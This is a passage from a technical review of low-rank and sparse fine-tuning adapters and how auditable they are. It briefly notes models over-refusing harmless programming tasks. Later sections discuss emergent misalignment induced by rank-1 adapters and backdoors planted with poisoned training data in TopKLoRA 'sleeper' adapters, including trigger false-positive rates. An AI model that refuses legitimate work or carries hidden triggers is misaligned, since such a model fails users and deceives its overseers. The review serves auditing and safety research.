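LoRA's advantage may be smaller than it looks, though. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained both methods at a learning rate of 0.00005, whereas Thinking Machines Lab's results suggest using a rate about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have kept more of the reasoning. Choosing the best of ten LoRA checkpoints also favours LoRA, because some checkpoints will score well by luck. This may partly explain why the adapted 7B model appears to reason better than the original, which was not selected in this way.

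Over-refusal may also account for part of the safety tax. The standard software for the programming tests starts each reply with a phrase that introduces a finished script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this phrase, partly because it led the fully fine-tuned model to write code that it would otherwise often have refused to write. A model that refuses a harmless programming task scores zero on it, even if it could write the program.

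#### Why a higher rank can do harm

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the rank of the adapter on the 14B model. Reasoning fell as the rank rose, though only slightly between rank 1 and rank 8. Safety also fell between rank 4 and rank 64, but full fine-tuning was safer than rank 64. They suspect that intermediate-rank adapters are harder to optimise. At the end of training, rank 1 was best for both safety and reasoning. Across all ten epochs, it gave the best trade-off between safety and AIME scores, and nearly the best between safety and GPQA scores.

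Full fine-tuning changed many more directions in each matrix. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured the stable rank of these changes, which roughly counts the directions that account for most of a change. It is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. In most layers it was between about 40 and 100, although one direction was enough to teach the behaviour.

A simplified linear model shows how this could damage reasoning. In the model, a single weight matrix already solves an old task, and a new task depends on input directions perpendicular to the ones the old task uses. The old task's directions contain only noise in the new training data. Any weights that still respond to those directions add noise to the output, so full fine-tuning reaches its lowest loss by learning the new task and erasing the old one.

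An adapter of rank r can't do everything at once. If it uses q of its directions to learn the new task and the other r − q to erase the old one, the lowest loss it can reach is

F(q) = s² Σ_{i>q} aᵢ² + σ² Σ_{i>r−q} bᵢ²

Here a₁, a₂, … are the singular values of the matrix that solves the new task, from largest to smallest, and the b's are those of the matrix that solves the old one. The signal has variance s² and the noise has variance σ². The best adapter uses the q that minimizes F(q).

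For example, let s and σ both be 1, and suppose the new task has one singular value of 3 and the old task has ten singular values of 2. The loss starts at 9 + 40 = 49. A rank-1 adapter can reduce it to 40 by learning the new task or to 45 by erasing one direction of the old task, so it learns the new task and leaves the old one intact. A rank-5 adapter learns the new task and also erases four of the old task's ten directions. A rank-11 adapter erases all ten.

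Low rank doesn't always protect the old task in this model. If the old task's singular values were 4 instead of 2, the rank-1 adapter would reach a lower loss by erasing one of them, and it would learn nothing new. The protection depends on the new task being simple and having a strong enough signal. Refusal seems a good candidate for such a task, because earlier work found that a single direction in a model's activations can control it. But real networks are not linear, and training rarely reaches the lowest possible loss, so the argument shows only that this mechanism is possible.

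Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that, in most layers, LoRA's updates overlapped slightly less with the original weights than full fine-tuning's did, and suggested that this might be why LoRA disturbed reasoning less. Removing more of the overlap after training brought small and inconsistent gains. Shuttleworth and colleagues' intruder dimensions are another reason for caution about this explanation, since they also overlap little with the original weights but are associated with worse performance on the original task.

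#### Which matrices and layers matter

In the MLPs of these models, the gate and up projections bring activations into the neurons, and the down projection carries the result back out. Adapting only the up projections worked about as well as adapting all three matrices, and better on the programming tests. Adapting only the gate projections or only the down projections worked less well. Adapting the attention matrices as well made little difference, which agrees with what Thinking Machines Lab found for other kinds of training.

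In the 14B model, an adapter on the middle layers (17 to 32) did as well as, or only slightly worse than, one on every layer. Adapters on early or late layers gave a poorer trade-off. Earlier studies of refusal had also found that safety-related features often emerge in the middle layers.

These results would give an auditor much less to inspect. The 14B model has 48 layers, so a rank-1 adapter on the up projections would have 48 latents, and one on only the up projections in layers 17 to 32 would have 16. Each latent could still be polysemantic.

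#### A case where LoRA failed

LoRA did not work well on every model Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested. On Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose assistant, it gave no good balance between safety and instruction following.

One possible reason is that the two tasks are too alike. The linear model assumes that the old and new tasks use perpendicular input directions. This is plausible for competition mathematics and harmful requests, which look very different, but less so for harmless and harmful instructions, which can have nearly the same wording. Training a model to refuse harmful instructions could easily make it refuse harmless ones too. Small models may also have less capacity to keep the two apart.

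This case matters more for most chatbots than the success with reasoning models does. A rank-1 safety adapter that leaves mathematics intact may still impair instruction following. Full fine-tuning may do no better, so the case isn't necessarily evidence for it.

### What does sparsity for efficiency cost?

"Sparse" can describe an adapter's weights, its computation or its activations. With sparse weights, most entries of the update are zero. With sparse computation, training skips some of the arithmetic. With sparse activations, only a few latents act on each token, as in TopKLoRA. Sparse activations help an auditor most directly, because they limit which latents could have affected a given token. Methods built for efficiency mostly use sparse weights or sparse computation.

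#### Sparse computation

*SparseLoRA* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2025) speeds up training by skipping parts of the frozen model. For each batch, it estimates which channels matter most, using an approximation of the original weights that takes little compute, and then uses only those channels. The adapter stays dense. It ​keeps the full computation for the tokens the model is learning to produce, for the most sensitive layers, and for up to the first 10% of training.

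Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.08 on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following, with GPT-4 as the judge. After training on part of the WizardLM dataset, it scored 6.03 with ordinary LoRA and 6.06 with SparseLoRA. The 0.03 difference is too small to matter, and both adapters improved on the base model by enough that a serious loss from SparseLoRA would have shown. SparseLoRA used 53% of ordinary LoRA's computation and trained 1.5 times as fast.

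Results on arithmetic were similar. With Llama 3 8B, SparseLoRA scored 81.1 and LoRA scored 81.0. On two Llama 2 models, SparseLoRA scored 0.8 to 0.9 points lower than LoRA. These results depended on the safeguards. When Khaki and colleagues skipped computation for every token, including those the model was learning to produce, the score for Llama 3 8B fell to 47.1.

SparseLoRA was compared with LoRA, not with full fine-tuning. Both adapters covered only the attention matrices, where Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA performs worst, so SparseLoRA may have matched a baseline that already trailed full fine-tuning. The finished adapter is also no easier to audit than an ordinary LoRA adapter, because it is still dense.

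#### Sparse weights

Cadenhead and colleagues restrict training to a few columns of each weight matrix. In their simplest method, cLA, A is fixed as an identity matrix followed by zeros:

A = [I_r | 0]

Multiplying an input by this A just picks out its first r entries. The update BA therefore changes the first r columns of the weight matrix and leaves the rest as they were. The table gives some of the results at rank 16, as percentages of correct answers:

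| Model and test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | cLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, FOLIO (logic) | 60.7 | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| TinyLlama, LogiQA (logic) | 47.5 | 41.5 | 39.1 |
| TinyLlama, CLUTRR (family relations) | 42.0 | 37.4 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, CLUTRR | 50.3 | 48.7 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenBookQA (science) | 88.8 | 87.5 | 87.3 |
| DeBERTa v3 Base, MRPC (paraphrases) | 85.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

On LogiQA, cLA trails full fine-tuning by 8.4 points and dense LoRA trails it by 6.0, so comparing only cLA with full fine-tuning would overstate the effect of sparsity. cLA beats LoRA on three of the other tests, even though it trains only B and so has about half as many trainable weights when the matrix is square.

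An adapter whose A is random and frozen is a fairer comparison, since it also trains only B. With Llama 3 8B, cLA scored 1.1 points lower than this adapter on OpenBookQA and 3.8 points higher on CLUTRR. Some variants were less reliable, such as one that trains a series of random sets of columns and scored only 53.7 on OpenBookQA. The sparse methods cut training time by 5–10% and peak memory by 5–15%. Cadenhead and colleagues didn't test safety or open-ended instruction following.

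Fixing A solves one of the auditor's problems by preventing M from mixing the latents, since any M other than the identity would change A. Each latent in cLA has a definite meaning in the narrow sense that it reads one known entry of the input vector. But these entries are usually polysemantic, and cLA always uses the first r of them, regardless of the task.

LoRI, another sparse method from 2025, has a similar limitation. Cadenhead and colleagues describe it as freezing a random A and zeroing entries of B with a mask chosen for each task. Again M can't mix the latents, but each latent reads a random direction. The mask shows which output entries a latent can affect, but these are no more likely than the input entries to stand for single concepts.

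SpaRTA, the method in *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (Rios, Dognin and colleagues, 2025), trains only a small random selection of the model's weights and the final classification layer, without any low-rank structure. Freezing 99% of a 7-billion-weight model reduces training memory from 56 to 14.8 gigabytes. Rios and colleagues tested SpaRTA on the GLUE language-understanding tasks and IMDB film reviews, and described it as "quite competitive" with LoRA. They left out tests of generated text because these are harder to score, so the results provide little evidence about instruction following.

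Rios and colleagues also found that the changes full fine-tuning makes to Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B are generally not low-rank. They argue that LoRA works because it limits how much a model can change, and that other limits could also work. Their finding fits the high stable ranks that Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because full fine-tuning can make a high-rank change even when a low-rank one would be enough.

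SpaRTA is probably the hardest of these adapters to interpret. Training 1% of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix changes about 168,000 entries, or roughly 41 per row. Such scattered changes generally have full rank, so the update has no bottleneck with a few latents for an auditor to inspect. The auditor can list exactly which weights changed but can't learn anything about the task from that list, because SpaRTA selects the weights at random before training.

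## What do rank-1 adapters lose, and can they be read?

A rank-1 adapter has a single latent for each adapted matrix, and only that latent's scale and sign are ambiguous. Researchers have used rank-1 adapters, and some far smaller ones, to find out how little of a model has to change during fine-tuning. They have mostly trained models to solve mathematics problems, where the loss of capability is often small. Interpreting the trained adapters has proved harder than preserving capability.

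### A rank-1 adapter for reasoning

Ward and colleagues trained their adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct over five epochs to predict worked answers to 1,000 problems, written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapter had 448 latents, 256 on attention matrices and 192 on MLP matrices, and less than 0.03% as many weights as the model. They tested the adapted model on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond).

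| | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Capability gap | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 points | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 1.2 points | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 1.0 point | 90% |

On AIME, for example, the recovered fraction is

(50.0 − 23.3) / (60.0 − 23.3) = 26.7 / 36.7 = 73%

These percentages are imprecise. The AIME scores match 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, so one more correct answer from the adapter would have raised its recovered fraction to 82%. Two equally good models could differ by about 25 points by chance on a test this short, and the gaps on the other two tests could also be due to chance. The adapter may have matched full fine-tuning or lost several points.

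The training set was also small, at roughly 10 million tokens. By Thinking Machines Lab's rough estimate of 2 bits per weight, an adapter this size could store somewhat under 20 million bits, while the data would contain about 10 million bits. The experiment therefore didn't fill the adapter's capacity. Ward and colleagues expect models trained on more data to learn mechanisms that theirs lack.

### What the 448 latents respond to

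Ward and colleagues used the language model GPT-5-mini to label each latent from the 64 training passages on which the latent was most active. GPT-5-mini wrote a description of at most ten words and then graded the latent. A latent counted as cleanly monosemantic if its description was specific and clearly fitted every passage. The middle grade was for broad or noisy descriptions that still fitted every passage, and the lowest grade meant that some passages didn't fit. For comparison, Ward and colleagues graded the first 60 neurons in each MLP of the original model.

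About 22% of the adapter's 448 latents were cleanly monosemantic, and the share for neurons was similar. One latent was active on the word "Wait", and another on single-letter variables and exponents. The latents responded more often than the neurons to mathematical symbols, solutions, problem instructions and phrases people use when reasoning aloud.

Ward and colleagues then trained an SAE on all 448 activations together. It learned about 2,000 usable features, of which about 16 were active on a typical token. Under the same grading, 62% were cleanly monosemantic and another 22% were broad but consistent. One feature responded to "is" in mathematical definitions, and another to the formula for the volume of a sphere.

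Cutting the rank to 1 wasn't enough to make the adapter readable, because the researchers still needed an SAE to describe most of its state in words. The SAE's labels refer to features rather than single latents. A feature can be a pattern across many latents in different layers, so an auditor can't necessarily remove it by setting one latent to zero.

The grades may be a little too high, because the same language model wrote each description and judged it, and it saw only the strongest passages. A rank-1 latent has no threshold, so it is active to some degree on almost every token. A label based on 64 passages may not cover its weaker activations. Ward and colleagues suspect that automated labels often miss a feature's true role.

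A label describes what activates a latent, which may differ from what the latent does to the model. Ward and colleagues reported inconclusive results when they tried to change the model's behaviour by pushing it along the adapter's directions. They had to push more than 50 times as hard as normal to get a noticeable effect, and the model then became very likely to backtrack, for example by writing "Wait".

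Ablation gave clearer evidence, though only about large groups of latents. Setting all the attention latents to zero reduced retention to 50% on AIME, 87% on MATH500 and 28% on GPQA-Diamond. Setting all the MLP latents to zero reduced it to 13% on MATH500 and 17% on GPQA-Diamond, and lowered the AIME score to 13.3%, below the base model's. On GPQA-Diamond, the two ablations therefore removed 72% and 83% of the improvement, respectively. These losses add up to more than the whole improvement, so the groups seem to depend on each other, and an auditor can't simply divide the improvement between them.

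### Rank-1 adapters and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with rank-1 LoRA in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. A single rank-1 adapter should be ideal for auditing, because everything the model learned during fine-tuning passes through one latent and one write direction.

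Masiak and colleagues summarise two findings about that direction. Turner and colleagues associated its rotation during training with the onset of misalignment, which might have given developers a warning sign. Isayama, Ramirez and colleagues then found the same rotation in training on benign data (*Emergent Misalignment as a Distributional Phase Transition in Rank-1 LoRA Fine-Tuning*, 2026), so a developer who relied on it would get false alarms.

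In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the rank-1 experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and checked at each step whether the adapter's vectors were moving in a straight line or doubling back. The adapter misaligned the model. Its vectors turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but misaligned answers didn't rise at that point. In later phases the vectors turned repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

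*An Emergent Mirage* is weaker evidence than the result on benign data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) criticises a failed replication, apparently this one, for using one dataset with no repeated seeds, null model or significance test.

Rao and colleagues measured misalignment by asking eight harmless questions 50 times each and having a judge model rate the answers. They also tried StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and saw no strong signal, because emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to harmless questions. A developer who tested a fine-tuned model only with harmful requests could miss the misalignment.

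An auditor who studies a low-rank adapter can also draw the wrong conclusion about what full fine-tuning would have done. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with a rank-32 adapter made the model broadly misaligned, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Nor is an adapter that learns its task less well necessarily safer. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, the loss on test data fell steadily as rank rose, but misalignment peaked at intermediate ranks. The researchers stored the model at lower precision for ranks above 192, which may have affected the results at those ranks.

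### Trained steering vectors

A rank-1 latent writes in one direction, with a strength that depends on the input. A steering vector is simpler still. It is a fixed vector s that the developer adds to the residual stream h at some layer, for every token:

h′ = h + s

The vector s doesn't depend on the input, so it has no read direction to interpret. Developers can train such vectors, but they often compute them by subtracting the model's activations on one set of prompts from its activations on another.

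In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer in four Qwen and Llama models, each with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. They trained and tested on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and MATH (harder). When the training and test problems came from the same set, the vectors scored between 6.6 points below and 6.9 points above full fine-tuning, and scored lower in six of eight cases. Rank-4 LoRA was usually closer to full fine-tuning, trailing it by 1 to 3 points in seven of the eight cases.

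Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vectors sometimes beat full fine-tuning because training so few parameters limits overfitting. Full fine-tuning may also have underperformed because they tried only a narrow range of training settings. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the answer format, since an answer earned a reward only if the model put it in a box, and Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 0.6% on GSM8K.

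A follow-up, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a vector at one layer at a time. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks:

| What was trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 |
| A vector at the last layer | 29.4 |
| A vector at the best single layer | 40.1 |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9 |
| All weights | 43.8 |

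The vectors at every layer recovered 97% of full fine-tuning's improvement. These scores come from sampling, in which the model picks each token partly at random. When the untrained model always chose its most likely token, it scored 24.8, so about 10 points of the improvement may come from less random output.

The last-layer vector has an unusually complete explanation. No later layer processes it, so it can only raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. It mostly made answers begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the untrained model's score by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. But this vector scored 10.7 points below the best single-layer vector. The more effective vectors in the middle of the model are harder to explain because later layers transform their effects.

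#### Do the vectors have readable meanings?

One way to read a vector from any layer is to find the output tokens it points towards. In their first study, Sinii and colleagues took the 50 closest tokens for each vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and asked another language model to sort them into topics. A middle-layer vector pointed towards words about correctness, and a late-layer one towards words such as "because" and "therefore". The researchers called the vectors highly interpretable but noted that the method ignores everything the later layers do.

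*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to vectors in Qwen3-4B and compared them with random directions. From layer 2 to layer 20, the closest tokens were mostly unrelated fragments and symbols, and the vectors favoured particular tokens barely more than random directions did. A language model asked to sort 50 tokens into topics will probably find some topics, so a comparison with random directions is a better test. But the two studies used different models and training methods, so both descriptions could be accurate.

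Cai and colleagues also found that more than one vector works. They trained a vector at each of several layers, then a new set perpendicular to the first, and so on. On a science test, the first set scored 67.5% and the eighth 62.0%. By contrast, two perpendicular vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained for mathematics performed worse than the originals. If several unrelated directions can produce the same behaviour, an auditor who labels one has explained this fine-tuned model, but not every way a model could learn the behaviour.

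#### How far the results extend beyond mathematics

Cai and colleagues tested science, programming and instruction following as well as mathematics. They first improved each model by reinforcement learning, then trained vectors in the original model so that it imitated the improved one. One vector at each controlled layer recovered over 85% of the gain from full fine-tuning on most tasks. On Qwen3-4B, this meant training 40,960 parameters, about 0.001% of the model.

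The instruction-following result is encouraging, but the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the result doesn't show that the model could follow new kinds of instruction.

Fixed vectors also worked poorly near the output. When Cai and colleagues let the strength of a single direction vary from token to token, performance improved at all four late layers they tested. A version with the same number of weights but a constant strength didn't produce the improvement. In late layers, at least, some capability depends on responding to the input, so interpreting a latent that does this requires explaining what it responds to.

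### Adapters with a few hundred weights or fewer

A rank-1 LoRA adapter on every matrix of Qwen2.5-7B has about 2.5 million weights, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which can have as few as one. It starts from the singular value decomposition of each original weight matrix and keeps the largest components, U, Σ and V. The update is

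UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where the P's are small random matrices that never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and several weight matrices can share the same numbers.

Morris and colleagues trained these adapters by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with recovered fractions in brackets:

| Trained numbers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
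|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 (66%) | – |
| 196 | 53.2 (87%) | 43.7 (29%) |
| 392 | 54.4 (95%) | 52.8 (70%) |
| 100,352 | 54.6 (96%) | 55.0 (80%) |
| All weights | 55.2 | 59.5 |

The two models are the same size, but the second needed far more trained numbers to get close to full fine-tuning. The scores for full fine-tuning and the untrained models come from another team's paper, while Morris and colleagues chose the best of seven learning rates for each adapter size, so the comparison may favour the adapters. The best-known result, 91% on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers, is also hard to judge because the untrained model's score is 76% in the text but 88.2% in the results table. The higher score would leave an improvement of only about 3 points.

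The training method makes a large difference. With 13 trained parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91% on GSM8K and supervised training reached 83%. With 120, the scores were 95% and 84%. Morris and colleagues argue that a reward shows which part of an answer mattered, while supervised training pushes the model to store every detail of the examples, relevant or not. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a result from image generation that is consistent with this. A LoRA adapter recovered more than steering vectors of the same total size after supervised fine-tuning, but not after reinforcement learning.

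Cai and colleagues' results suggest that the source of the training text matters too. In one set-up, they trained the vectors with ordinary supervised training on text from the reinforcement-trained version of the same model, and the vectors still recovered most of the gain. Vectors did much worse at imitating models that differed more from the original. As the difference grew, full fine-tuning did best, then LoRA, then vectors. This is a problem for auditing, because the datasets that most need an audit often contain text by unknown people or models, and a developer would normally use them for supervised training.

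Tiny adapters are not easy to read either. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 matrices to adapt, so each number in a 13-number adapter (26 bytes in total) controls about 15 matrices on average. Each number scales a random mixture of directions that Morris and colleagues fixed before training, and nothing in the method encourages that mixture to match a concept, so an auditor could read all 13 numbers and still not know what the model had learned.

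## Can an adapter with few active latents match a dense one?

TopKLoRA and a similar method, STAN, limit how much an auditor has to read by letting only a few of an adapter's many latents act on each token, instead of cutting the adapter to rank 1. Other sparse adapters have matched or beaten dense ones on benchmarks, so a large loss of capability isn't inevitable. Whether TopKLoRA can match a dense adapter is still an open question, because its developers have published no direct comparison of how well sparse and dense adapters follow instructions.

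### One forward pass through TopKLoRA

Like an ordinary adapter, a TopKLoRA adapter sits beside a frozen weight matrix. It multiplies the input x by A and replaces negative results with zero, which gives z = ReLU(Ax). It then keeps the k largest entries of z, sets the others to zero, and multiplies the result by B:

update = (α/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax))

For Gemma-2-2B, Masiak and colleagues mainly used 64 latents per matrix and kept 8 active. They used about the same ratio for two Qwen2.5 models, keeping 5 of 42 latents active in the smaller and 12 of 100 in the larger.

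Consider a toy adapter with four latents, k = 2 and a scaling factor of 1. Its inputs and outputs have only two entries each:

| Latent | Reads from (row of A) | Writes to (column of B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | (2, 2) |

Here is what it does to three inputs, next to a dense adapter with the same A and B:

| Input | Ax | Active latents | Sparse output | Dense output |
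|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 2, −3 | 1 and 3 | (3, 2) | (−2, −3) |
| (1, 3) | 1, 3, −2, −1 | 1 and 2 | (4, 3) | (2, −1) |
| (−3, −1) | −3, −1, −2, 3 | 4 | (6, 6) | (2, 3) |

On the input (3, 1), latent 2 is positive but not among the two largest, so the output is 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2). The last input is the first with its signs reversed. The dense adapter reverses the signs of its output, but the sparse one switches to a different latent. Only that latent is active, even though k is 2, because the other three are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero.

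Masiak and colleagues describe each latent as a conditional steering vector. Its row of A sets a condition. When the input meets that condition, the adapter adds the latent's column of B, and it adds more the better the input matches. Each token receives a sum of at most k of these vectors. An ordinary steering vector has the same strength on every token, which Cai and colleagues found to be a handicap in late layers.

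This description fits some latents better than others. Masiak and colleagues adapt seven matrices in a layer. Only two of them, the attention output and the MLP's down projection, write to the residual stream, where steering vectors normally act. A latent on one of the other five changes the attention mechanism's inputs or the MLP's hidden activations. An auditor can see when such a latent is active and what it adds, but its effect on the text depends on the frozen model's subsequent computation.

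TopKLoRA's latents also differ from SAE features, which reconstruct existing activations with some error. The latents are trained to change the model's behaviour, and together they make up the whole update, so the adapter has no remainder outside them for an auditor to explain.

### Why the latents can't be mixed

An invertible matrix M can mix a dense adapter's latents without changing its output. In TopKLoRA, almost all such changes alter the output because of the ReLU and the selection step, and even rescaling a single latent can do so. For example, multiplying latent 2's row of A by 4 and dividing its column of B by 4 leaves the dense adapter's output unchanged. In the sparse adapter, the same change raises latent 2's activation on the input (3, 1) from 1 to 4, so latent 2 replaces latent 3 in the selection and the output changes from (3, 2) to (4, 1).

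Renumbering the latents and rescaling all of them together are the only safe changes. Neither affects which texts activate a latent most strongly, so two auditors with equivalent versions of an adapter would examine the same latents.

This applies to one trained adapter, and training again with another seed could produce different latents. Even a latent that cannot be mixed with its neighbours may respond to several unrelated concepts.

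### How do unselected latents learn?

Selection makes training harder. If the adapter doesn't select a latent, a small change to that latent's activation doesn't affect the output, so the gradient doesn't indicate whether the latent would have been useful. A latent that starts out weak could stay unused permanently.

Masiak and colleagues deal with this using a straight-through estimator, which computes the output with one formula and the gradients with another. Let m be a list with a 1 for each selected latent and a 0 for each of the others. The estimator also computes a soft version of this list:

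m̃ = k softmax(z/τ)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, with the largest fractions for the largest numbers. The temperature τ controls how strongly it favours them, and Masiak and colleagues kept it at 1. The adapter multiplies each latent's activation by its entry in

g = m + m̃ − stopgrad(m̃)

where stopgrad tells the training software to treat a term as a constant. When the adapter computes its output, the last two terms cancel, so g equals m and only the selected latents act. When the software computes gradients, it ignores the constant term and follows m̃, which depends on every latent.

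For the input (3, 1) in the toy adapter, z is (3, 1, 2, 0), the hard list m is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the soft list m̃ is about (1.29, 0.17, 0.47, 0.06). Suppose the loss would fall if the second entry of the output were larger. Latent 2 would add 1 to that entry if the adapter selected it, while the softmax-weighted average contribution of all four latents is about 0.56. Because latent 2 would contribute more than the average, training raises its activation at a rate of 0.17 × (1 − 0.56), or about 0.08. After enough steps, latent 2 may enter the top two.

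The estimator doesn't pass a gradient to every latent on every token, because the ReLU still blocks the gradient when a latent's pre-ReLU activation is negative. An unselected latent's column of B doesn't change either, because that column's gradient is multiplied by g, which is zero. Tokens on which a latent isn't selected can therefore affect when it activates, but not what it writes.

To test whether the estimator matters, Masiak and colleagues trained adapters on one layer of Gemma-2-2B in three ways, with two seeds each. The first version used the soft list. The second used only the hard list, so unselected latents got no gradient. The third, called the boundary surrogate, gave most of the extra gradient to latents near the selection cut-off.

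| Estimator | Loss on ordinary instructions | Latents that were never active, out of 448 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft list | 1.1490 and 1.1493 | 7 and 4 |
| Hard list only | 1.1510 and 1.1483 | 5 and 2 |
| Boundary surrogate | 1.1484 and 1.1495 | 1 and 1 |

The choice between the hard and soft lists made almost no difference. One of the two hard-list runs had the highest loss and the other had the lowest, so changing the seed mattered as much as changing the estimator. The soft list was meant to reduce the number of unused latents, but it didn't. It might still help in a much wider adapter, where more latents compete for each place on the list.

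It is unclear whether the fine-tuning loss alone shaped the latents. Masiak and colleagues write that they trained TopKLoRA only on that loss, but the model card for 15 Gemma adapters of this design, interpretable-finetuning's *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*, also lists three small penalties, decorrelation, ortho and usage. Judging by their names, these penalties discourage latents from being active together, keep their directions apart and spread activity across the latents.

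The card is older than the paper, so the paper's adapters may come from later runs without the penalties. If those adapters were trained with the penalties, that could explain why so few latents went unused even without a special estimator. It would also weaken the argument that the fine-tuning loss alone can produce distinct, useful latents.

### How well do the trained adapters follow instructions?

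Masiak and colleagues trained each adapter on 10,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, plus 500 poisoned copies that planted a backdoor. A judge model then marked the replies to new instructions from 1 to 5. Some of these instructions came from Alpaca, and others from a separate dataset called No Robots. The table gives the average marks for Gemma-2-2B before any ablation:

| Adapted layers | Latents | Alpaca | No Robots |
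|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Layer 19 | 448 | 2.78 | 1.81 |
| Layers 15 to 23 | 4,032 | 3.15 | 2.16 |
| All 26 layers | 11,648 | 3.44 | 2.68 |

The base model scored almost the lowest possible mark, and all three adapters clearly improved on it. The poisoned examples did no visible harm, since adapters trained without them scored within 0.03 points of these three.

Performance depends heavily on which layers have adapters. The single-layer adapter achieved 73% of the all-layer adapter's improvement on Alpaca, but only 48% on No Robots. A developer who tested it only on instructions like those in the training data would underestimate how far it fell short of the all-layer adapter.

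Adapting all the layers instead of one also raises the number of trainable weights from 3.2 million to about 83 million, but this probably isn't the main reason for the higher marks. By Thinking Machines Lab's rough estimate of 2 bits per weight, even the single-layer adapter could store about 6.4 million bits. The training set had 10,500 examples of at most 512 tokens each, which comes to at most 5.4 million bits of new information at roughly one bit per token. A more likely reason is that one layer, three quarters of the way through the model, has too little influence over the rest. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that middle layers worked better than late ones for safety training, so a single adapter placed earlier might do better.

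#### The missing comparison

Masiak and colleagues also trained dense adapters of the same rank in the same places. For these they report retention, the share of the improvement that survived the removal of the backdoor, but not the scores before removal. Retention compares each adapter with itself, so a sparse adapter could have high retention and still follow instructions less well than a dense one. The published results therefore can't establish their claim that TopKLoRA is a step towards interpretable models "without compromising model performance".

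One test does compare the intact adapters directly, but it measures something narrower. A backdoored model should give its planted response only when the trigger is present, so Masiak and colleagues ran each model on 1,000 prompts without the trigger. With one adapted layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B, five dense adapters gave the planted response 20 times in total, and five sparse ones gave it 3 times. In the other five combinations of model and placement, dense and sparse adapters each gave it 3 times in 25,000 prompts. The sparse adapters were at least as good at distinguishing prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The one large difference is weaker evidence than the counts suggest, because every seed used the same prompts and all five dense adapters failed on the same one, which asked the model to name an emotion.

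There are also theoretical reasons to expect a small gap. An adapter that can use 8 of 64 latents can reproduce any dense adapter of rank 8. A rank-8 adapter on all the layers of Gemma-2-2B has about 10 million weights, which by the same rough estimate could store about four times the information in the training set. If TopKLoRA did much worse than a dense adapter here, it would probably be because training failed to find one of the good solutions available to it. Zhao and colleagues' sparse adapter did slightly better than its dense counterpart, although it was also larger.

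Masiak and colleagues say their 2025 workshop paper on an earlier version of TopKLoRA reported initial results on downstream tasks and on automated interpretability, in which a language model labels the latents as if they were SAE features. That version had no ReLU, so its results may not carry over. The 2026 paper repeats neither test. It lists the meaning of individual latents as unstudied and includes no standard benchmark of safety or instruction following, such as StrongREJECT or IFEval.

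### STAN

The developers of STAN did compare a sparse adapter with ordinary LoRA on standard tests. *STAN*, short for sparse adaptation, computes

h = W₀x + (1/k) D TopK(Ex)

E and D do the same jobs as A and B, but the layer of latents between them is much wider than an ordinary adapter's bottleneck. The module's designers call it a sparse autoencoder, and it has the shape of one, but it adds an update to the adapted layer's output instead of reconstructing an activation. The formula has no ReLU, so when fewer than k latents are positive, the adapter also selects some negative ones, which subtract their write directions.

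The table compares STAN with LoRA on seven tests from GLUE, using DeBERTaV3-base, a small model for classifying and comparing texts. STS-B is scored by correlation with human ratings, here multiplied by 100:

| Test | LoRA | STAN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 93.7 | 94.8 | +1.1 |
| MNLI | 88.6 | 89.7 | +1.2 |
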